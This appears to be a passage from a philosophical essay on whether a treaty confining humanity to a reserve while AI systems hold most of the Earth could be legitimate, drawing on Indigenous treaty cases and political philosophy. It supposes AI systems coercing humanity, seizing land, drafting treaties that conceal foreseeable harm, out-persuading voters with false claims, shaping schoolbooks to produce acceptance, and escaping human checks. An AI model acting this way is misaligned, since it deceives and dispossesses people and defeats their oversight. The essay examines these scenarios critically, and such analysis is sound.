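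Canada's Federal Court took a middle position in *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025), when it cancelled a decision by the country's nuclear regulator. Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025) reports that the court described the standard as a "right to a robust process". The law firm Torys (2026) adds that for the disposal of nuclear waste, the court required deep consultation and negotiations aimed at a mutually accepted arrangement. Canadian law on the Declaration is still developing. British Columbia's Court of Appeal held in *Gitxaala* (2025) that judges may decide whether the province's laws are consistent with it. Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes* reports that the Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear an appeal.

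A right to a process is worth something when a court can cancel the result, as the Federal Court did. Without such a court, AI systems could listen carefully to humanity for ten years and then take nine-tenths of the Earth anyway. A reserve that required people to move would also fall under the strictest part of the Declaration. Colombia's Constitutional Court, which the Expert Mechanism cites, requires consent whenever a project would displace a people or threaten its existence. By analogy, people should have a veto over losing the land where they live, though probably not over what happens in distant galaxies.

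### Terms that nobody can check

Suppose the AI systems draft a clearly written treaty of 300 pages. One clause gives humanity all the land above sea level within certain borders, forever. Lawyers in every country read it and find nothing wrong. But the AI systems know that heat from their factories will raise the sea over two centuries and leave people with a third of the land they expected. Everyone understands every sentence and nothing in the treaty is false, but the AI systems have not told people about a likely harm, and people will discover this only when the sea rises. At Waitangi, anyone who knew both languages could have pointed out the difference between the two texts, whereas here perhaps only the drafters could have seen the problem.

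Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court let judges use a program that predicted whether offenders would commit new crimes, even though its developer could have explained how it worked but chose to keep that secret. With a far more capable AI system, even complete openness might not help, because no human could follow the explanation.

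Rost is writing about AI systems that govern people, and consent to a treaty requires less understanding. A farmer can sell a field without knowing why the buyer wants it, as long as he knows what he is giving up and what he will get. But humanity might depend on the AI systems for those facts too.

Rost describes how people handle a milder version of this difficulty with central banks. With help from a few economists, legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint a different one. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. Rost argues that with a radically more capable AI system, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's performance for themselves. The system might also influence the measures they use to judge it. Rost adds that several AI systems checking one another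 might do better than one.

This argument is more convincing about broad goals than about simple promises. People could see whether machines had crossed a border, or whether the food had arrived, without understanding anything about AI. A treaty of such promises would be much easier to judge than one in which the AI systems promised to help humanity flourish, though it could still contain a clause like the one about the sea.

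### Would people be talked into it?

The AI systems might also argue for their own offer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recent systems persuade people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI system, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

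Debaters moved people 8.3 points further towards the proposal than a conversation about something unrelated did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but still finished about 4 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

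Quantity seems to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI systems only tied with the coached debaters when limited to human speed and length. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and true and false claims seemed to work about equally well. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

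The experts in these experiments competed with the AI systems to persuade other people, so the results don't show that an AI system could win over a specialist in treaty law. Participants also had little to lose, talked to a stranger and heard only one side in each conversation. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations.

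Persuading someone doesn't invalidate her consent, since she may have changed her mind because she learned something true. The finding about false claims is more worrying for a vote on a reserve than the AI systems' higher scores, because voters who had accepted false claims wouldn't know what they were agreeing to. Organisers could limit both sides to messages of human length and hold a second vote a year after the first. Nobody has tested either precaution in a real referendum, and AI systems that talked to voters every day might keep their persuasive effect from fading.

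### Doctors, lawyers and second opinions

People often give valid consent to things they can't check. A patient can't tell whether her surgeon's judgement is sound, and a couple buying a house may sign papers that only their solicitor fully understands. So humanity's ignorance doesn't automatically invalidate its consent. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the risks a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about, and it didn't expect patients to learn medicine. But patients can believe what a doctor tells them partly because other people are likely to catch a doctor who lies.

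A good solicitor knows about as much law as the solicitor on the other side and works only for her own client. Humanity's human advisers would be independent but far less capable than the drafters. AI advisers might be capable enough, but people would have reason to doubt their loyalty if the drafters had trained them or if the advisers would share in whatever humanity gave up. Weaker AI systems that people had tested for years might be the best choice. They might be able to check terms they couldn't have written, as a mathematician can often check a proof she could never have found. But a complete proof includes every step, while a treaty can leave out important facts, as the treaty did when it didn't mention that the sea would rise.

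A surgeon has another reason to be honest, since she could be held liable and lose her licence and savings. Courts could do little to AI systems that could ignore them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) also predicts that AI agents will write, interpret and enforce law, so the AI systems that drafted the treaty might also judge complaints about it. In the early case, people could use their remaining leverage to insist on independent tests of the treaty's main claims before signing.

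A second surgeon usually has no reason to hide the first one's mistake, but rival AI systems would have a reason to hide each other's tricks if they all expected a share of the land. They might expose those tricks if humans could reward them for it, or if one group would lose out when another got a good bargain. Two AI systems arguing opposite sides might also cancel out each other's persuasive advantage, though Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one persuader in each conversation.

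Humanity would sign a permanent treaty only once, so it could not check earlier results the way a patient can ask how a surgeon's past operations went. Besides being easier to authorise, a thirty-year treaty would be easier to judge, because people could examine the AI systems' record before renewing it. That record would be weak evidence, though, if the systems expected to become much stronger during those thirty years. They might then keep every promise just to win a permanent treaty.

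## Can a reserve become legitimate later, or without valid consent at all?

Suppose humanity accepted a tenth of the Earth under threat of death. Two hundred years later, everyone who signed is dead, the AI systems have kept their promises, and people on the reserve are healthy. Nine in ten of them say they accept the arrangement. The original consent was invalid, but objecting to it now might seem pedantic. Conquerors took much of the world's land, yet few people think that every present owner holds it wrongfully.

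A defender of the reserve could argue that later generations have made the agreement legitimate, or that an arrangement this good never needed anyone's consent.

### Ratifying a coerced treaty

People often lose the right to complain about a bad bargain by going along with it. If a woman finds out that a seller lied about her car's mileage but drives it for five more years, she can hardly ask for her money back. Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains a similar rule. A state that discovers an error, a fraud or a bribed negotiator, but keeps treating the treaty as valid, can no longer use the defect to get out of it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), which governments debated at Vienna, explain that without such a rule, a state could ignore a defect for years and raise it only when it wanted to leave the treaty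 for some other reason.

Article 45 doesn't apply to treaties that are void for coercion. The Commission reasoned that going along with a treaty counts as acceptance only if the state was free to object, and a coerced state may not be. A frightened state would keep quiet whether or not it had come to accept the treaty. By this reasoning, two hundred years of silence on the reserve wouldn't validate the agreement that created it.

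In the International Law Commission's debates, one member said that if the victim later decided it liked the terms, the parties could make a fresh treaty. According to the commentary, if the old treaty is void, the victim can make that decision "in a position of full legal equality" with the state that coerced it. Suppose a man signs away his shop at gunpoint. If the sale is void, he still owns the shop and the gunman has to make him an offer, whereas if the sale stands until he objects, he has to confront the gunman to get the shop back.

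Legal equality doesn't require equal strength. A small country that has just escaped occupation is the legal equal of its former occupier. AI systems could give humanity this kind of equality by admitting that the treaty was void and that people still owned the other nine-tenths of the Earth. But the International Law Commission also wanted the victim to be fully free from the coercion, which is harder to achieve. People would need good evidence that they could safely refuse, such as a long record of refusals that the AI systems had respected.

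The AI systems would also have to be ready to give the land back. Under the Convention, a coerced state can require the other side to restore things as far as possible to how they would have been, while the coercing state has no such right. If humanity turned down the new treaty and the AI systems kept the land anyway, the refusal would have achieved nothing. Restoring land after two centuries of factories might take decades. But if the AI systems offered to do it and kept sending food to people who refused, and people then freely chose the smaller reserve, the new agreement could be valid. It would give the AI systems a right to the land from that day, but not for the two hundred years before it.

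Some jurists told the Commission that the rule on coercion would be useless, because the threat that got a treaty signed would also get it carried out. The Commission answered that the United Nations now existed and could help enforce the rule. Nobody would be able to enforce it against AI systems with overwhelming power, so humanity could reach legal equality only if those systems chose to grant it.

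### Acceptance that power has produced

The people who say they accept the reserve haven't made a fresh agreement, but their acceptance might still help make it legitimate. The English philosopher Bernard Williams suggested how to judge such acceptance in essays published posthumously as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He thought the first question in politics is how to secure order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. A ruler who secures order by terrorising people has only replaced one danger with another. So anyone who claims authority has to offer each person under it a justification that makes sense to them and doesn't rest on power alone. Williams called this the basic legitimation demand. The Spartans didn't try to justify their rule to the helots, the people they had enslaved, and so treated them as enemies they happened to live among.

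To meet the demand, AI systems would need to explain to a ten-year-old on the reserve why they hold most of the planet. "Your ancestors signed a treaty" would satisfy her only until she asked why they signed. "We stop other AI systems from killing you" would be a better answer, provided it was true and the other systems weren't their own copies.

She might find either answer convincing if the AI systems had written her schoolbooks. Under Williams's critical theory principle, accepting a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that it is supposed to justify. Otherwise a ruler could become legitimate through propaganda. But the principle only rules out the girl's acceptance as evidence of legitimacy. The reserve might still be legitimate for some other reason.

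The first generation's acceptance clearly fails this test, because they accepted the reserve out of fear of the AI systems. Their great-great-grandchildren aren't afraid. They may have been taught that the treaty was a rescue, never met anyone who lived outside, and come to see a small territory as normal.

Williams admitted that it is hard to say when power has "produced" a belief. French children learn in state schools that the republic is good, and many of them still think so as adults. If being taught this makes their acceptance worthless, then people's acceptance of any government is worthless. People on the reserve might approve of it because they are safe and well fed, and these are sensible reasons even though the AI systems' power produced the safety and the food.

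In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams proposed testing a belief by asking whether people would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A French woman probably won't be troubled to learn that officials designed her civics lessons, but a man on the reserve probably will be if he learns that the AI systems removed every account of the threat from its libraries.

It would also help to know whether approval depends on the terms. Suppose 90% of people approved of the reserve, and the AI systems then took half of it. If 90% still approved a year later, we would learn very little from their approval about whether the terms were good. If approval fell to 20%, the earlier 90% would look more like a real judgement. AI systems could provide evidence in gentler ways, by letting humans run the schools and archives and by letting young people live outside for a few years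 before anyone asked their opinion.

But AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters might be able to produce approval that passed all these tests. Nobody on the reserve could then tell whether people had accepted the reserve for good reasons. It would be wrong to give the AI systems the benefit of the doubt, because they would have made it impossible to tell.

Williams thought that under modern conditions only a liberal order makes sense to people. Woons objects in *Beyond Multiculturalism* that this lets states dismiss Indigenous claims to self-government as relics, after spending generations damaging the societies in which those claims were obvious. "Colonialism becomes its own reward," Woons writes. After humanity had spent two hundred years on a reserve, someone who wanted the rest of the Earth back might sound as absurd as someone who wanted the Roman Empire back, largely because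 the AI systems had held the land for so long.

### Waldron on changed circumstances

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that a holding that began unjustly can become just if circumstances change enough. He imagines groups living on a dry plain, each with its own water hole. One group starts using another's hole as well as its own, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up the intruders' hole. The owners would now have to share their water even if the intruders had never trespassed, because people will otherwise die of thirst. So the intruders' use of the hole becomes just, although nobody has agreed to it.

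Waldron's argument rests on the idea that property rights depend on circumstances. A right to keep others away from water is reasonable when everyone has some, but not when others have none. He adds that people's claims may weaken as they build new lives without what they lost, while others come to depend on it. He doesn't say that the thesis vindicates present landholdings in New Zealand or anywhere else. For that, someone would have to show that justice now requires the present distribution.

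This condition would be very difficult for AI systems to meet. The intruders needed the water, but AI systems that can build on asteroids and other planets have plenty of resources elsewhere. They would lose so little by leaving the Earth to people that a shortage can't justify their having nine-tenths of it.

They might reply that a hundred billion digital minds now live in those nine-tenths, did nothing wrong, and can't all move quickly. If such minds can suffer, this matters, just as it matters that settlers' grandchildren have nowhere else to live. But it supports giving them time and somewhere to go, or a share of the land while they need it. The AI systems also caused this change themselves, unlike a drought, which is nobody's fault. If causing such a change could justify keeping land, a party that can copy itself could keep any territory by filling it.

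Critics of Waldron worry that his thesis might encourage thieves to hold on to what they took and hope that circumstances change. Waldron recognises the danger, but it doesn't show that the intruders should die of thirst. A second criticism seems stronger to me. The drought gives the intruders a right to drink, but no right to govern the owners or lock them out. Indigenous nations lost their self-government as well as their land, and no shortage explains why others should govern them. If the AI systems came to need part of the Earth, humans might have to share it with them, but should still have a say in how both sides used it.

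Supersession may also cover only part of what somebody took. *Negotiating Our Interdependence* (Luoma 2023) works out which land Canada should return to Indigenous peoples by considering how people use it now, who did wrong, what harm a return would do, and how much supersession covers. The answer could differ for a family's house and an empty government forest, even if both were taken under the same treaty. Similarly, AI systems might be entitled to keep a city full of digital minds but not the wilderness around it.

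A reserve that began justly could also become unjust under Waldron's thesis. Suppose humanity freely agrees to a tenth of the Earth in the early case, and rising seas later cover most of that tenth. If entitlements respond to circumstances, the AI systems' right to the other nine-tenths may shrink, and they would have to make room for humans there regardless of the treaty's terms.

### Settlements with the descendants

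Some governments have tried to repair old injustices by making new agreements with the victims' descendants. In 1998 Ngāi Tahu settled their historical claims against the Crown over its land purchases in New Zealand's South Island. They received NZ$170 million and a formal apology, and the Crown admitted that it had acted unconscionably in buying the land. The settlement was meant to be final, and the law now prevents courts and the Waitangi Tribunal from reopening those claims.

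This settlement is closer to the Commission's fresh treaty than two centuries of silence would be. The Crown admitted the wrong, dealt with the tribe's own representatives and sought its members' approval. But it had also kept nearly all the land, so if Ngāi Tahu had refused, they would have had little except a lawsuit. By common estimates they received less than 2% of what they had lost. In 1994 the government had announced a NZ$1 billion cap on all such settlements combined, which Māori overwhelmingly rejected. Ngāi Tahu probably bound themselves not to bring the same claims again, but they didn't make the old purchases valid. The Crown's apology implies that those purchases were unfair.

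After more than two decades of negotiation, the Nisga'a of British Columbia reached an agreement with Canada that took effect in 2000. Their chief, Joseph Gosnell, praised negotiation as the most honourable way to settle such disputes. According to Woons, they gave up over 90% of their traditional lands for about C$200 million and control of 1,992 square kilometres, and 61% supported the deal. Woons thinks the Nisga'a voted under duress, because their way of life was under threat and many wanted some relief.

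This goes further than the evidence allows, because many people who vote for a compromise wish they had better options. The Nisga'a could have returned to court, which Bond Head's listeners on Manitoulin could hardly have done. But Canada and the province caused much of the pressure, which is a reason to doubt the clauses that ended claims nobody had yet thought of. The equivalent with AI systems would be a new treaty in which humanity gave up every claim, "known or unknown", in return for part of what the AI systems had taken.

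In the Australian state of Victoria, by contrast, colonists took the land without a recognised treaty. NITV's *Treaty in Victoria explained* (2026) describes Australia's first treaty between a government and its First Peoples, which became law in November 2025 and took effect that December. The treaty created a permanent elected body, Gellung Warl, which started work in May 2026. Gellung Warl can hold the government to account and make rules on certain matters that affect First Peoples, but it can't veto laws, and the treaty doesn't affect private land.

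The conservative Coalition won the November 2026 state election by a landslide. Before the election, it had promised to introduce a repeal bill within 100 days of taking office and to replace Gellung Warl with a government department (Gooley, 2026, *Sole Aboriginal treaty faces potential axe in Australian election*). In early December, the body's members were grieving and waiting for a meeting with the new government (NITV, 2026, *‘Lots of emotions’*). Jidda Clark, chair of the independent Treaty Authority, accepts that parliament can repeal the legislation, but he says that one party can't end the treaty itself, which also has approval under Aboriginal law (UA.News, *Wilson pledges to scrap Victoria Treaty agreement*).

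Clark may well be right that the promise survives repeal, since tearing up a written promise doesn't release people from it. But the First Peoples would still lose the institution that the promise created. If AI systems made a new and fairer agreement with humanity, people could lose the institution it created in the same way whenever the systems' successors changed their minds. The agreement would be much more valuable if it gave people control of land, food and energy as well as a council that the AI systems could close.

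Changed circumstances probably give the roughly seven million people now living in Victoria a right to stay, even though their predecessors had no treaty, but they don't justify giving the state's parliament final authority over how First Peoples govern themselves.

### What people would have agreed to

If no actual agreement is good enough, the AI systems could appeal to a hypothetical one. Surgeons do this when they operate on an unconscious stranger because he would surely agree if he could. His likely wishes matter because nobody can ask him, and if he wakes up and says no, they have to stop. Living humans can be asked, so AI systems that wanted their land would have to ask them. People who aren't born yet are more like the patient, but only until they are old enough to be asked.

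Immanuel Kant used imaginary agreement differently, as a test of whether a law is just. In a 1793 essay, he held that a law passes if a whole people could agree to it, even if they would currently refuse. This avoids Dworkin's objection, because the test doesn't depend on anyone having promised anything.

To apply Kant's test to a reserve, we have to decide how much power each side has in the imaginary negotiation. If the AI systems can still take everything, people would agree to almost any terms, so whatever the stronger side wanted would pass the test. John Rawls addressed this problem by imagining people who choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Suppose they also didn't know whether they would be humans or AI systems. If the AI systems were conscious and outnumbered humans by a million to one, a chooser would probably give them most of the universe but make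 sure humans had a secure home. If AI systems couldn't be well or badly off, a chooser would have no reason to set anything aside for their sake. So to justify a reserve this way, we would first have to find out whether AI systems have experiences.

David Estlund offers another route in *Democratic Authority* (2008). In his example, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash. It would be wrong for him to refuse, so Estlund argues that his refusal has no effect and that she has authority over him anyway. By this reasoning, humanity's refusal might not count if refusing was wrong. That is plausible if people refuse to let digital minds use a few asteroids that nobody needs. It is much less plausible if they refuse to leave their homes, because people are usually entitled to say no to that.

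### Authority that serves people

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that someone can have authority over you without your consent. On his "service conception", she usually has it if following her directions would help you act on the reasons you already have better than relying on your own judgement would. For example, if you want to avoid poisoning your family, a toxicologist has authority over you about which mushrooms are safe, even if you never agreed to it, but only within her expertise.

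At first this seems to strongly favour AI systems. They would probably know far more than any human about medicine, earthquakes and how to prevent wars, so people might act better by following their directions on all three. Overwhelming power would also help, since a rule against building dangerous weapons does little good if nobody can enforce it.

Raz also added conditions that would limit the authority of AI systems over a reserve. One is that an authority doesn't extend to matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. A brilliant matchmaker has no authority over whom you marry, even if you would choose badly. Where people live, how they raise their children and what kind of society they want seem to be matters of this kind. Another condition is that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. If no human could check the AI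 systems' advice, as Rost fears, the systems might fail this condition even if the advice was excellent.

A reserve that met Raz's conditions would therefore be more like a country with excellent public services than a possession. AI systems could issue evacuation orders and quarantine rules, and people would have a duty to follow them. They could also forbid actions that endangered everyone. But being good at giving directions doesn't entitle anyone to land, just as knowing what you should eat doesn't entitle a doctor to your kitchen. Nothing in the service conception would give the AI systems nine-tenths of the Earth.

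### Fair terms and the value of peace

People may have a duty to support fair arrangements, whether or not they agreed to them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty of justice to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. Most people think they should obey their country's traffic laws, even though they don't remember consenting to them.

This duty could justify a reserve only if the reserve's terms were fair regardless of each side's strength. The AI systems would have to respect what people already had a right to, divide the rest on a principle that didn't favour themselves, and give humans an effective way to object. They would also have to let people reopen the terms, because a division fair for eight billion people may be unfair for twenty billion.

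Peace can justify an arrangement that falls short of this. If disputing an old border would start a war that killed millions, the people it disadvantages may have a duty not to dispute it. They owe this duty mostly to one another, and it doesn't imply that the other side has a right to the land it holds. Similarly, a hostage may have a duty to his fellow hostages not to provoke the gunman. A modus vivendi between humanity and AI systems could likewise be worth keeping for centuries without being legitimate.

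There are also some terms that peace can't justify. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit defends many unjust compromises for the sake of peace, but rules out those that establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. On this view, a small but decent reserve might be acceptable, but one where AI systems bred people for amusement would not be, even if refusing it meant war.

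This ground would also weaken as humanity became less able to fight, because the AI systems could then keep the peace by leaving people alone. If the only danger to peace is that the AI systems might attack, they can't cite that danger as a reason to keep the land.

### Simmons on what a good arrangement lacks

The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that a government can be useful, fair and better than any alternative, and still lack a right to rule particular people. Similarly, an excellent restaurant has no right to charge people who never ordered a meal. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), Simmons separates two questions that others often treat as one. A state is justified if it is a good thing to have. It is legitimate over someone only if it has a special right to impose duties on her and force her to obey, and Simmons thinks this right must come from some interaction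 between them, usually her free consent.

Simmons used a similar example against Rawls in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He imagines an institute that helps philosophers and is perfectly just in how it distributes benefits and burdens. It then starts demanding dues from every philosopher, including those who never joined. They seem to be entitled to refuse. Rawls says that people should comply with just institutions that "apply to them". Simmons asks what makes an institution apply to someone, and suspects that the answer will involve consent after all.

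If Simmons is right, none of the substitutes gives AI systems the right that a valid treaty would have given them. Even if a reserve passed Kant's test, met Raz's conditions and kept the peace, a woman who had never agreed to it would owe the AI systems no special obedience. She might have good reasons to stay inside, such as not frightening her neighbours or not damaging a digital city. The AI systems would have to appeal to reasons of that kind, as anyone could, rather than to their own authority.

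Critics say this makes government impossible. Hughes's *Is Political Obligation Necessary for Obedience?* describes an exchange in which Thomas Senor argued that states couldn't punish anyone if people had no duty to obey them. Simmons answered that some acts, such as murder, are wrong whatever the law says, and that anyone may punish them. On this view, a state that enforces only such rules does no wrong, even if nobody has consented to it. Hughes finds the answer weak because people have never agreed on what these natural rules are.

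That problem would be worse on a reserve. Few people would complain if AI systems stopped a man from murdering his neighbour or releasing a plague. Their justification would be much less certain if they punished him for crossing the border to visit his family's old farm. Whether he had done wrong would depend on who owned the farm, which the two sides disagree about, and the AI systems would be the ones to decide.

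Waldron defends the natural duty against Simmons in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993). He argues that people who live close together inevitably clash over land and resources, so they need one common set of rules. If a fair and effective set already exists, they should follow it and not set up a rival. They can't opt out of sharing a river as they could opt out of joining a philosophers' institute. This is a good reply where humans and AI systems depend on the same air, water or orbit, but it requires the rules to be fair to both sides. It also gives AI systems no reason to govern the inside of a reserve whose people rarely affect them.

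Simmons's view also allows a reserve to become legitimate one person at a time. AI systems could offer each adult a real choice between joining the reserve on its terms and living elsewhere with enough land and supplies, and repeat the offer to every generation. Only those who freely joined would have given the AI systems rights over themselves, not neighbours who refused or children who had not yet chosen for themselves.
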